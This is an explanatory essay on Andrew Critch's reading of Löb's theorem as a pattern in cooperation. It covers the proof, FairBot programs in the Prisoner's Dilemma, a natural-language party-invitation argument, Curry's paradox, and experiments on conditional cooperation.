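# Andrew Critch on Löb's theorem as a pattern in everyday human reasoning

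## What does Löb's theorem say, and why connect it with cooperation?

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. In such a system, showing that a statement would be true if it were provable is enough to prove the statement. The mathematician Andrew Critch reads the theorem as an account of beliefs that come true because someone holds them. If two people each cooperate because they expect the other to cooperate, their expectations are correct because they hold them. Critch argues that people sometimes do come to cooperate this way.

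Critch has a PhD in mathematics from UC Berkeley and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He now runs the company Encultured AI and spends about a day a week at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He made his case in a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. On 24 December 2022 he posted a simplified proof of the theorem. On 1 January 2023 he restated the argument in English, as a party invitation, and on 17 January he applied it to feelings of cooperation. Two more posts, on 5 February and 2 March, are about a related result, Payor's lemma.

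A month before the series began, Critch stated the theorem informally in *Open technical problem*: if agents believe that believing a certain prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it. Part of its appeal for him was practical. Two agents who try to predict each other by imagining each other's thoughts soon have to imagine the other imagining them, and so on without end. A self-fulfilling argument would let them avoid this regress.

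### Provability from outside and from inside

The theorem uses two symbols that are easy to confuse, ⊢ and □. The first is used to talk about a formal system from outside. The system here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and "⊢ 1+1=2" means that PA can prove 1+1=2. The box, □, is used within the system's own language. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers that arithmetic can express. Under this coding, □(1+1=2) is the arithmetical sentence that amounts to "PA can prove that 1+1=2", so □, unlike ⊢, can appear in the lines of PA's proofs.

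Several readers of *Löb's Lemma*, the post of 24 December, had trouble with the distinction, and one asked why Critch didn't treat the two symbols as the same. He replied with an example. If PA is consistent, then □(1=0) is false, so the sentence □(1=0)→(2=3) is true, because in logic "if X then Y" is short for "not X, or Y". But PA cannot prove that sentence. Someone looking at PA from outside can therefore know things about its proofs that PA cannot prove.

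The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three rules for the box:

- Necessitation: from ⊢A, conclude ⊢□A. A proof of A has a code number, and PA can check by calculation that the number codes a proof of A.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢□A→□□A. PA can carry out the reasoning behind necessitation for itself.
- Distributivity: ⊢□(A→B)→(□A→□B). Given a proof of A→B and a proof of A, one can write them out one after the other and add B as the last line.

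Necessitation and distributivity take a few lines to justify. Internal necessitation takes about a dozen pages, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, which omits the details. The two necessitation rules look alike, but the plain one applies only to a statement that PA has proved, whereas the internal one is a conditional that PA proves for every A, including false ones.

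### The theorem

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that a consistent system cannot prove it. Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that ⊢H↔□H. Does PA prove H? It is hard to see what would settle the matter either way. Löb's answer covers a great deal more than H:

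If ⊢ □p→p, then ⊢ p.

Half of H's definition is □H→H, so H meets the condition, and PA proves it.

The philosopher Graham Priest points out in an essay for Inference (2021) that, by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □p→p only for those statements p that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □p→p amounts to "if PA proves p, then p is true". Anyone who trusts PA accepts this for every p, so one might expect PA to be able to prove it for every p too.

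Letting p be a false statement, such as 1=0, shows how strong the theorem is. PA refutes 1=0, so proving □(1=0)→(1=0) is equivalent to proving ¬□(1=0), which expresses PA's consistency in its own language. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1=0. So if PA can prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same example shows why the talk of prophecies needs some care. Löb's theorem does not make false statements true. A consistent system never proves □p→p for a p that it can refute. The arrow also does not stand for causation. PA proves □(1+1=2)→(1+1=2), but 1+1=2 would be true even if nobody had proved it. Critch's gloss, "would make it come true", fits only where the truth of p depends on someone finding a proof of it. Arithmetic offers no obvious cases of this, but agents who act on proofs do, and that connects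 the theorem with cooperation.

### Critch's short proof

The usual proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, and in November 2022 Critch blamed that sentence for much of the confusion. In *Open technical problem*, he asked for a proof that doesn't need it. He wanted a "Quinean" proof, named after the quine, a program that prints its own source code. Such a proof would refer to itself as a whole, as human documents often do but single sentences rarely do. He guessed that he could write one if he spent three months on it. The less ambitious December post keeps the self-referring sentence but separates the steps that depend on the theorem's assumption from the steps that don't.

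The sentence Ψ satisfies ⊢Ψ↔(□Ψ→p). In English, Ψ is equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then p". A standard result, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that such a sentence exists for any p. Gödel's sentence comes from the same construction.

What Critch calls Löb's Lemma is the claim that □Ψ and □p are equivalent. The theorem needs only one direction, from □Ψ to □p. Suppose □Ψ. Then:

1. □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
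2. □(□Ψ→p), because PA proves that Ψ implies □Ψ→p, and distributivity carries the box across that implication.
3. □p, from 1 and 2 by distributivity.

Dropping the supposition leaves ⊢□Ψ→□p. Conversely, if p holds, then □Ψ→p holds for any Ψ, so □p gives □(□Ψ→p), which gives □Ψ by the definition of Ψ. Neither direction assumes anything about p. Critch's intuition is that Ψ has almost no content apart from the p at the end, so it amounts to p for the purpose of writing proofs.

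With the lemma in hand, and the assumption that ⊢□p→p, the theorem takes six lines:

1. ⊢ □Ψ→□p, by Löb's Lemma.
2. ⊢ □p→p. This is the theorem's assumption, and it enters the proof only here.
3. ⊢ □Ψ→p, from 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ Ψ, because line 3 is the very statement to which Ψ is equivalent.
5. ⊢ □Ψ, from 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ p, from 3 and 5.

The proof in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* has twelve lines, and Critch's six are in effect its last six, so the full argument is not really shorter. But Critch's version makes it easy to see where the assumption is used. The lemma shows that if Ψ is provable, then p is provable. Line 2 then uses the assumption, that p is true if it is provable, to get from the provability of p to p itself.

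That missing step also separates the theorem from a paradox. If we replace "provable" with "true", Ψ becomes something like "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and a very similar argument, known as Curry's paradox, proves that Santa Claus exists. That argument works for every p because p follows immediately from "p is true". Löb's theorem requires a proof of □p→p first, which is impossible for most statements.

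Priest thinks the usual account accepts this contrast too easily. He argues that every instance of □p→p is true, so a good axiom system for arithmetic should prove them all. Some systems do, but they tolerate contradictions and give up modus ponens, the step from A and A→B to B, and the proof of Löb's theorem fails in them. Those are major concessions, but his examples are still a useful warning for anyone who wants to extend the theorem beyond arithmetic, because they show that it applies only to reasoners who follow particular rules.

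A commenter on *Löb's Lemma* raised a narrower doubt about the rules. Dropping a supposition relies on the deduction theorem: if PA with X as an extra axiom proves Y, then PA alone proves X→Y. The commenter pointed out that this step fails when combined with necessitation. Assuming P, using necessitation to get □P, and then dropping the assumption gives P→□P, which is not a law of provability. Critch agreed and added a caveat to the post. If PA plus X proves Y, it need not prove □Y, because the box still refers to PA without X. His counterexample takes the consistency statement ¬□(1=0) as both X and Y. PA with that axiom trivially proves the statement, but it does not prove that PA alone can prove it. The lemma is unaffected, because the rules it uses under the supposition are theorems of PA.

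Another reader showed that the proof doesn't need the deduction theorem. Applying distributivity twice to the definition of Ψ gives ⊢□Ψ→(□□Ψ→□p), and internal necessitation gives ⊢□Ψ→□□Ψ. Together they yield ⊢□Ψ→□p, without a supposition that later has to be dropped. Critch accepted this but kept his own version, which he finds more intuitive and which needs fewer parentheses.

Another commenter thought that Critch's split hides the theorem's computational content. If one reads proofs as programs, a proof of □p→p is a function f that takes the code of a proof of p and returns a proof of p. Löb's theorem then supplies a fixed point of f, which is a proof that results from giving f that proof's own code. The commenter gave a one-line version built much like the Y combinator, which lets functions call themselves in languages with no built-in recursion. The criticism seems fair, because Critch's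 six lines are easy to check but the self-application they rely on is hidden in the construction of Ψ.

Critch would probably have accepted this description. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his blog about an earlier result, he wrote that he suspected Löb's theorem was a "fixed-point-finding phenomenon" that could appear well outside formal logic, even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning. He added that this was much harder to state formally. In posts from 2022 and 2023, he extended this idea to people.

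### Two programs that cooperate

The example linking the theorem to cooperation comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the ordinary one-shot game, rational players defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

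One program that does well in this setting cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe but brittle, since a trivial difference in the code makes it defect. Barasz and colleagues instead proposed FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that the other player will cooperate with it. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because PA cannot prove that a defector will cooperate.

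The outcome is less clear when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual defection seems as natural an outcome as mutual cooperation. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates", B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and c be "A and B". From the way the programs work, PA can prove A↔□B and B↔□A. Suppose □c. A proof that both cooperate gives a proof that each does, so □A and □B. But □B gives A, and □A gives B, so c follows. PA can carry out this reasoning, so ⊢□c→c, and by Löb's theorem, ⊢c. Both programs therefore find the proofs they are searching for, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

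The two programs' cooperation can be called a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cooperate because there is a proof that they will, and the proof exists because they are built to cooperate when they find one. Neither has to run the other's code or guess at its reasoning.

The same argument doesn't prove that both defect. Suppose PA could prove that they do. The first FairBot defects only if it finds no proof that the second cooperates, and a proof that the second defects rules that out only if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the argument fails. Cooperation and defection differ here because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The case would be different for a program that needs a proof to defect but not to cooperate, and presumably also for a person who trusts others until given grounds for suspicion.

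FairBot as described may have to search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch's technical work removes this requirement. His preprint *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), uses it to show that programs with limited proof search can cooperate while remaining unexploitable.

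Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put the limited version into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They too call the hypothesis that such a program tests about its own copy "self-fulfilling". The result holds once the permitted proof length is large enough, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit figure for that length as an open problem. He also describes a rival approach that does not need Löb's theorem. Programs simulate each other, but each has a small probability of acting without simulating, so the chain of simulations ends. Its supporters consider this approach more robust and easier to follow than the Löbian one. Cooperation between transparent programs is therefore not by itself evidence that Löb's theorem is behind it.

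FairBot's proof starts from A↔□B, an exact fact about how a program behaves, and people don't have facts that exact about each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, came closer to the human case by treating institutions as players that can read one another's rules, as when one company studies another's bylaws. Individuals have nothing so complete to read. Levine notes that they get only partial access to each other's intentions, through tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and that they rely on contracts and audits where those signals fall short.

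## Can the same argument be made in ordinary English?

In *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language*, posted on 1 January 2023, Critch gives a version of the argument that needs no arithmetic. A party host has sent some people a plain invitation, but one person gets only this message: "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited." Critch argues that the recipient can work out from these words that they are invited. He means this argument to stand on its own, without appeal to Löb's theorem, as evidence that the pattern behind the theorem is found in any language that people can use to discuss reasoning in that language.

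### The party invitation

Critch uses "implicit" in an unusual sense, to mean that something follows logically from what the recipient knows. Explicit knowledge therefore counts as implicit too, since every statement implies itself. A reader of a draft objected that people mostly use the word for things nobody has stated. Critch replied that people also mostly use "mammal" for animals other than humans, but humans are still mammals. He also pointed to implicit trust, which stays implicit even when one person declares it to another. He preferred the word to "provable" or "deducible" partly because he planned to write about trust and agreements, and people don't say "I trust you provably."

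In this section, □ means "it is implicit that" and p means "you're invited to the party", so the host's message is □p→p. The sentence Ψ is "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited to the party." Line 0 describes Ψ, and the rest of the argument follows the same order as Critch's six-line formal proof.

| Line | In symbols | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ψ↔(□Ψ→p) | Ψ means the same as "if Ψ is implicit, you're invited" |
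| 1 | □Ψ→□p | If Ψ is implicit, you're implicitly invited |
| 2 | □p→p | If you're implicitly invited, you're invited (the host's message) |
| 3 | □Ψ→p | If Ψ is implicit, you're invited |
| 4 | Ψ | Ψ holds |
| 5 | □Ψ | Ψ is implicit |
| 6 | p | You're invited |

Producing a sentence like Ψ in arithmetic requires the diagonal lemma, but in English the words "this sentence" are enough. Line 0 only spells out what they refer to.

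Line 1 is harder, and Critch asks readers to stare at it for a full minute. Suppose that Ψ is implicit. The recipient can work through the reasoning that leads to Ψ and see that Ψ is implicit, so it is implicit that Ψ is implicit (□□Ψ). By Line 0, it is also implicit that if Ψ is implicit, then the recipient is invited (□(□Ψ→p)). Together, these make it implicit that the recipient is invited (□p). None of this depends on the host's message.

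The message comes in at Line 2. Together with Line 1 it gives Line 3, which is Ψ spelled out, so the recipient can assert Ψ at Line 4. Everything so far follows from what the recipient knows, so Ψ is implicit, which is Line 5. Lines 3 and 5 together yield the invitation.

### Curry's paradox again

Long before Critch, a referee of Löb's 1955 paper took its proof out of arithmetic, noticing that the method "leads to a new derivation of paradoxes in natural language". Lionel Shapiro and Jc Beall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017), identify the referee as Leon Henkin, whose question Löb was answering. *Notes to Curry’s Paradox*, in the same encyclopedia, includes a remark by the logician van Benthem that this reverses what happened with Gödel's theorem, where a familiar paradox about truth inspired a result about provability. In Löb's case, the result came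 first and led to the paradox. The earliest English argument like Critch's was therefore a proof of something absurd, and he needs a reason to think that his own is any better.

His reason is that Curry's sentence is about its own truth, while Ψ is only about its own implicitness. The difference shows up in the steps of the paradox. Let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose that C is true. Then if C is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that C is true, Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves, without the supposition, that if C is true, Santa Claus exists. That is C itself, so C is true, and Santa Claus exists.

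In his Inference essay, Priest compares this argument with Löb's proof by using one letter for both "is true" and "is provable". Both arguments start from a sentence that refers to itself, use the same supposition twice, and finish with the same two steps. They differ in the middle, because supposing that C is true gives C, and from that it follows that Santa Claus exists, whereas supposing that Ψ is implicit shows only that what follows from Ψ is implicit, and doesn't give Ψ itself. If p is "Santa Claus exists", the argument therefore gets only as far as Line 1, "if Ψ is implicit, it is implicit that Santa Claus exists". It can't go further unless a host supplies a Line 2 about Santa Claus.

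This defence is safe for PA, which cannot prove □p→p in general. It is less safe for people, because Critch defines "implicit" as following from things one knows. People can know only what is true, and whatever follows logically from truths is also true, so anything implicit in this sense is true. □p→p therefore holds for every p, whether or not a host has sent a message. A recipient who notices this can write □p→p at Line 2 with "Santa Claus exists" as p, and the remaining lines prove that he does. Shapiro and Beall derive a paradox of this kind, a version of the Knower, from a sentence built like Ψ but with "knowable" in place of "implicit". They use two harmless-sounding principles: whatever is knowable is true, and whatever one has established is knowable. Critch therefore seems to be wrong when he writes that, on his definition, sentences can talk about their own implicitness without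 paradox.

The obvious repair is to replace "knows" with "believes", since beliefs can be false. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025) examines a similar notion, what a person could deduce in arithmetic from premises they believe. Distributivity and ordinary necessitation hold whatever the person believes. The counterpart of internal necessitation, which Critch needs for Line 1, requires a further assumption. It is enough that a computer could list the person's beliefs or, Schwarz thinks, that whenever the person believes something, they also believe that they believe it. Löb's theorem then applies, so if a person's beliefs imply "if p follows from my beliefs, then p", those beliefs also imply p.

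With this repair, such a person's beliefs cannot imply their own consistency unless they are inconsistent, by the same reasoning that gives Gödel's second theorem. Schwarz finds this highly counterintuitive, and he first took it to mean that nobody can consistently believe their own mathematical beliefs to be consistent. When a commenter objected that a belief about the consistency of one's mathematical beliefs might not itself be mathematical, he agreed that his argument had a gap, though he still suspects a real paradox.

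The conclusion of the party argument also changes. A recipient who reasons from beliefs is committed to believing in the invitation, but that belief could still be mistaken. This is close to how Critch himself puts it in *Open technical problem*, where the prophecy "will be believed".

### What the recipient has to accept

The argument can fail even if the host's message is true. Suppose the host writes the message on a card and leaves it in a drawer. The recipient never sees it, has heard nothing about the party, and is not invited. Nothing the recipient knows implies an invitation, so □p is false, and the message is true because a conditional with a false first half is always true. Lines 1 to 4 are also true. The argument fails at Line 5 because Ψ does not follow from anything the recipient knows. Line 5 applies necessitation, which requires everything above it, including the host's message,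 to be part of what the recipient knows or believes.

Even reading the card may not be enough, because "implicitly invited" could mean that the invitation follows from what the recipient knew before reading it, or from what they know afterwards. If it means the first, the argument still fails, because reasoning that uses the message doesn't show that anything followed from what the recipient knew without it. Critch makes the same point about PA in his caveat to *Löb's Lemma*, which concerns proofs that use an added axiom. The host has to mean something like "If what you know, now that you have read this, implies that you're invited, then you're invited." The message therefore has to refer to itself, as Ψ does, and Critch hints at this when he imagines the recipient wondering whether "this very message" contains the implicit invitation.

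### Why it works for parties and not for debts

The same argument could start from the message "If it's implicit that you owe me 100 dollars, then you owe me 100 dollars." Every step works as it did before, with the debt in place of the party, but nobody would pay.

The recipient can refuse to accept Line 2 without thinking it false. If nothing they know implies a debt, the line is true for the same reason as the message on the card in the drawer. But adding it to their beliefs would commit them to the debt, and a claim from someone who wants the money is a poor reason to do that.

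A host is better placed to send the message because hosts decide who is invited. A host can sincerely adopt the rule that anyone who can work out from the message that they are invited is invited. That rule makes Line 2 true, and the recipient has good reason to believe it because it comes from the host. The same words from another guest would not make Line 2 true or give the recipient reason to believe it. The host's case resembles FairBot, whose cooperation depends on whether it finds a proof. The debt version would also work better coming from the debtor, because "If it's implicit that I owe you 100 dollars, then I do" is a promise, though a strange one. The argument's force depends mostly on whether the speaker has the authority to settle the matter, which the symbols leave out.

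Critch's example came out of an exchange under *Open technical problem*, where he had remarked that sentences seldom refer to themselves. Ben Pace, a LessWrong reader, pointed to "You are hereby invited to the party", in which "hereby" means "by this utterance". The exchange also includes the observation that "I hereby invite you" helps a speaker move from "describing the world" to issuing an invitation. In *All of Andrew_Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch credits Pace's comment with about 25% of his inspiration for the post. He also wondered whether a "hereby" construction might make Ψ more meaningful to, say, lawyers. But besides supplying self-reference, "hereby" marks a sentence that changes the facts when the right person says it. A host who says "You are hereby invited" makes the guest invited in one step, without Ψ.

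### Taking a hint

The recipient might also end up at the party through simpler reasoning. A person who receives the host's odd message will probably wonder why the host sent it. Hosts don't usually write to people they want to keep away, so the most likely answer is that the host is being playful and wants them to come. Critch's version is compatible with this explanation, because he describes the recipient as sensing that the host is "hinting around" before the argument begins.

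The Löbian argument and guessing at the sender's intention don't always lead to the same conclusion. "It would be a shame if you had other plans on Saturday" lacks the form □p→p, yet most people would take it from a host as an invitation. Conversely, suppose the host accidentally sends someone a document containing the rule for who counts as invited. The host isn't hinting at anything, but the Löbian argument still works if the recipient believes the rule and sees that it covers them. Few people would construct Ψ in that situation. In ordinary life, guessing at the sender's intention explains more cases and requires less reasoning. When someone correctly concludes that they are invited, this is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasons the way Critch describes, though that doesn't make his argument invalid.

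In the most substantial objection among the post's eight comments, a commenter doubted that "logically derivable" is a reasonable definition of "implicit", and thought that the proof depends on that definition. Even if the message said "logically derivable", one might have to build a logic inside English and make the phrase refer to it, and readers without training in mathematics or philosophy might understand the phrase differently. This seems right, and it counts against Critch's preference for a natural-sounding word. In everyday speech, a person might be implicitly invited because their partner is, or because they come every year. If the host means "implicitly" in that sense, Line 2 is about custom while Line 1 is about deduction, and Line 3 no longer follows from them. Another commenter, Ustice, was puzzled about why the invitations refer to themselves until he read the exchange about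 "hereby", and Critch added an explanation of the word to the post.

Critch also added a caveat, prompted by what he called a potential misreading, that arguments in natural language are "basically never 'theorems'". People are not perfectly rational in any precisely defined sense, so the premises of such an argument can hold while its conclusion remains unconvincing, and it will not always "play out like clockwork" in real minds. In the list of his LessWrong posts, the title now has "A Löbian argument pattern" in place of "Löb's Theorem". The caveat covers people who accept the premises but don't draw the conclusion, so it doesn't address the debt example, where a perfectly rational recipient would reject the premise.

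### Reasoning in language by AI systems

Critch wrote that he wanted to anticipate whether Löbian phenomena "can, will, or should arise amongst language-based AI systems". He thought the English argument could matter for agents that use language, much as the theorem matters for programs such as FairBot. He thought it plausible that AI systems reasoning entirely in natural language would soon be able to complete arguments like the one about the party. Ten weeks later, on 14 March 2023, he reported that GPT-4 could write quines, the self-printing programs that had inspired his search for a new proof.

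Completing the argument is only part of what Critch had in mind, because a system that can follow every line may still have no reason to accept Line 2 from another system. A direct test would have language models play a game while reading one another's code or reasoning, and check whether they cooperate because of an argument like this or just because training has made them agreeable.

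## Do people cooperate by this kind of reasoning?

The party argument shows only that people could reason in the pattern of Löb's theorem. After Critch published his 2019 paper on the theorem, a couple of dozen people asked him whether it might describe how humans naturally cooperate. In his post of 17 January 2023, he answers "probably sometimes". He thinks the pattern can occur as a series of feelings in people who have never heard of the theorem. He presents this as opinion and says that no systematic psychological studies back it up.

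### Two ways of being Löbian

Critch distinguishes two senses in which cooperation can be Löbian. It is functionally Löbian when people anticipate cooperation from one another, the anticipation causes them to cooperate, and their cooperation makes the anticipation correct. In this sense, only the theorem's assumption and conclusion have real-life counterparts. If c is "we will all cooperate", the assumption □c→c corresponds to the fact that anticipating cooperation would cause it, and the conclusion c corresponds to the cooperation that follows. Cooperation is procedurally Löbian when the steps in a person's mind also resemble the steps of the theorem's proof.

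The post also contains a looser definition of the functional kind, which requires only that anticipating future or unseen cooperation cause cooperation now. Suppose Ann helps a neighbour move house because she expects him to water her plants in August, and he would have watered them anyway. Her expectation caused her to help, but it didn't cause him to water the plants. Critch writes that the theorem fits only where a prophecy is self-fulfilling, so the stricter definition is the better one. His estimates of how common such cooperation is may rest on the looser one.

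### A group that feels wholesome

Critch illustrates the procedural kind with his own experience of spending time with a group and wondering whether they will end up doing something cooperative together. The box now means "this feeling checks out." A feeling checks out when the person goes over it in some way and comes away with the sense that it holds up. Critch leaves open how people do this, since it may differ between people. In the table, c is the feeling that everyone will do the cooperative thing, and Ψ is the feeling "If this feeling checks out, then we're all going to do the cooperative thing."

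| What Critch notices | In symbols | Place in the short proof |
|---|---|---|
| He has a tentative feeling, Ψ. He is sure what it says but does not yet believe it. | Ψ↔(□Ψ→c) | The self-referring sentence |
| There is little to Ψ apart from the anticipation of cooperation, so if Ψ checks out, that does too. | □Ψ→□c | Line 1, from Löb's Lemma |
| If cooperation checks out, he will feel part of a team and do his share. The others seem to work the same way. | □c→c | Line 2, the theorem's assumption |
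| Ψ resonates with him more and begins to feel true. | □Ψ→c, which is Ψ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| Ψ seems to check out, so the group is going to cooperate. | □Ψ, and then c | Lines 5 and 6 |

Critch says he has often had feelings like these among friends and family. He estimates that about 40% of his own intuitive cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian and about 10% is procedurally Löbian. He thinks other people's figures might be higher, because he is somewhat disagreeable by nature and the procedural kind seems to draw on a willingness to go along with others. He doesn't explain how he arrived at either number, so the 10% probably means only that the procedural kind happens occasionally. He also thinks most human cooperation is not procedurally Löbian, and maybe not even functionally so.

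### Cooperation that falls outside

Some cooperation isn't Löbian, because it doesn't depend on what the other person will do. In Critch's example of altruism, Alice gives Bob food because he is hungry, expecting nothing in return, and Bob later finds her wallet and returns it untouched. In his example of duty, Alice and Bob are farm inspectors, and Alice drives Bob to work each morning because it is her job. She does so even when he is cranky, and might continue if she learned that he was under investigation for embezzlement.

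Critch also excludes tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. This player responds to what the opponent has done rather than to what the opponent is going to do. Outside a formal game, the two are hard to separate, because people mostly predict what someone will do from what they have done.

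Critch's last example shows why it is hard to tell whether people cooperate by this kind of reasoning. He wants to be a bit nicer to Bob than Bob is to him. He senses that Bob is being 5/10 nice, so he is 6/10 nice in return. Bob then goes to 7, Critch to 8, Bob to 9, and finally both reach 10. Each may be reacting to the other's last move, or each may be counting on the other to stay nice, and an observer could not tell which. Critch thinks both could be happening at once.

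### Do feelings obey the rules of proof?

Critch repeats that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to people. But if the steps of the proof are to describe what happens in someone's mind, the rules behind those steps should hold at least roughly for feelings.

Distributivity is the easiest to accept. If it checks out that the group will help if Dana does, and it checks out that Dana will help, most people will feel that the group will help.

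Necessitation is harder. In the example, it is the step from Ψ beginning to feel true to Ψ checking out. The step is safe in arithmetic because checking means looking for a proof, and a finished proof is already there to find. A stronger feeling leaves nothing comparable to inspect. If checking means looking at other evidence, such as people's faces or how they behaved last time, a strong feeling can fail the check. If it only means noticing that the feeling is still there, the step always succeeds, but "checks out" adds little to "feels true".

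Internal necessitation would mean that when a feeling checks out, the fact that it checks out also checks out. Nothing in the example corresponds to this. The formal proof needs the rule to reach □Ψ→□c, but Critch reaches that line by sensing that there isn't much to Ψ. He has a feeling for each line of the short proof, but none for the steps inside the lemma, which contain much of the reasoning.

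The step □c→c has a further gap, because □c means that c checks out to one person, while c itself is about everyone. If cooperation checks out to Critch, then Critch will do his share. The others will do theirs only if it checks out to them, which isn't guaranteed even if they work the same way he does. Two FairBots avoid this problem because both search for proofs in the same system, so any proof one can find is also available to the other. Friends have to rely on something else, such as seeing one another's mood.

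Introspection can't easily settle whether the steps occurred. Someone with an ordinary hunch that the group will cooperate might also feel tentative at first, warm to the idea, become confident and then act. On Critch's own account, Ψ contains little besides the anticipation of cooperation, so it is hard to tell from such a hunch. He had also worked on the theorem for years by then, and a person who knows a six-line proof well may find its stages in an experience that would otherwise seem to have two or three. His wording allows for this, since he says he thinks, in retrospect, that the proof could describe his feelings well. Better evidence would come from people who described their feelings before learning about the theorem.

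### Trust and distrust can both fulfil themselves

The functional claim needs no access to hidden reasoning, and it resembles an idea sociologists have long known. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank that is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, which ruins the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads to behaviour that makes it true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, later writers rediscovered or renamed the idea, among them Karl Popper, who called it the "Oedipus effect". Functionally Löbian cooperation looks like a benign self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the belief need not start out false. The theorem would add something only if it explained what Merton's idea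 doesn't, such as which belief will come true when more than one could.

Merton observed that the bank's earlier stability also depended on belief, since it lasted only while depositors trusted the bank's promises. Let c be "the depositors leave their money in the bank". Expecting c helps bring about c, and expecting ¬c helps bring about ¬c. If a formal system proved both □c→c and □¬c→¬c, Löb's theorem would give c from the first and ¬c from the second, so the system would be inconsistent. Yet anyone who understands bank runs accepts both conditionals in their everyday sense without contradiction, and just doesn't know which outcome to expect. Everyday expectation therefore can't obey all the rules that the box obeys.

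Christopher King, a reader, raised a similar worry in a comment on Critch's February 2023 post about groups of agents who cooperate because of what they can prove. He asked whether the same assumptions would also prove that not everyone cooperates, and suspected that the system was inconsistent. He then withdrew the question, guessing that the agents were some kind of FairBot, which treats cooperation and defection differently.

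FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that both players cooperate (¬□c→¬c). To apply Löb's theorem to defection, we would need defection to follow from a proof of defection (□¬c→¬c). A comment under the same post infers the second formula from the first without mentioning the step, which assumes that the system is consistent. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

The difference saves FairBot, but it doesn't give people a reason to expect cooperation in general. Depositors are more like FairBot in reverse, since they leave their money alone unless they expect others to withdraw. Two programs that each withdraw exactly when they find a proof that the other will withdraw are FairBots with the labels changed, so the same argument proves that both withdraw. The theorem leads to whichever action the agents take only on proof, whether that action is good or bad for them. If depositors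 reasoned like these programs, it would predict a run on every bank, even without a rumour. Real depositors know that runs can happen, but on most days they leave their money in the bank.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have measured how much people's willingness to cooperate depends on others' cooperation. Critch doesn't discuss their experiments in his January post, and the comparison with Löbian cooperation is not his.

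The standard design comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), who put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. The students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Contributors therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token they put in, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, whatever the others did. But the group gained from every contribution. Each student ended with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

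Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, without knowing what anyone else would do. Each then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Real payments depended on the table of one randomly chosen member of each group and the ordinary contributions of the other three. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to protect and no later rounds to think about.

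Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when the others gave more, and 13 gave nothing in any row of the table. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Of the 22 conditional cooperators, only four matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave less than the others did. Just 11.9% of the entries in the cooperators' tables were higher than the contribution the student was responding to.

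The main pattern has held up in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined data from 17 of them, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and free riding was common, while people who gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave were very rare. Altruists and dutiful partners like those in Critch's examples therefore explain little of the behavior in these games, though a game among anonymous strangers gives people few reasons to act from altruism or duty.

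These results support part of the functional claim, since many people do cooperate more when others do. But the table records how someone would respond to contributions the others have already made, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to anticipation. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* describes extensive research in which people also contribute more when they believe others contribute more. The explanations it considers are reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion and anchoring on a number. Any of these could make something like □c→c true of a group without anyone using the reasoning in Löb's theorem.

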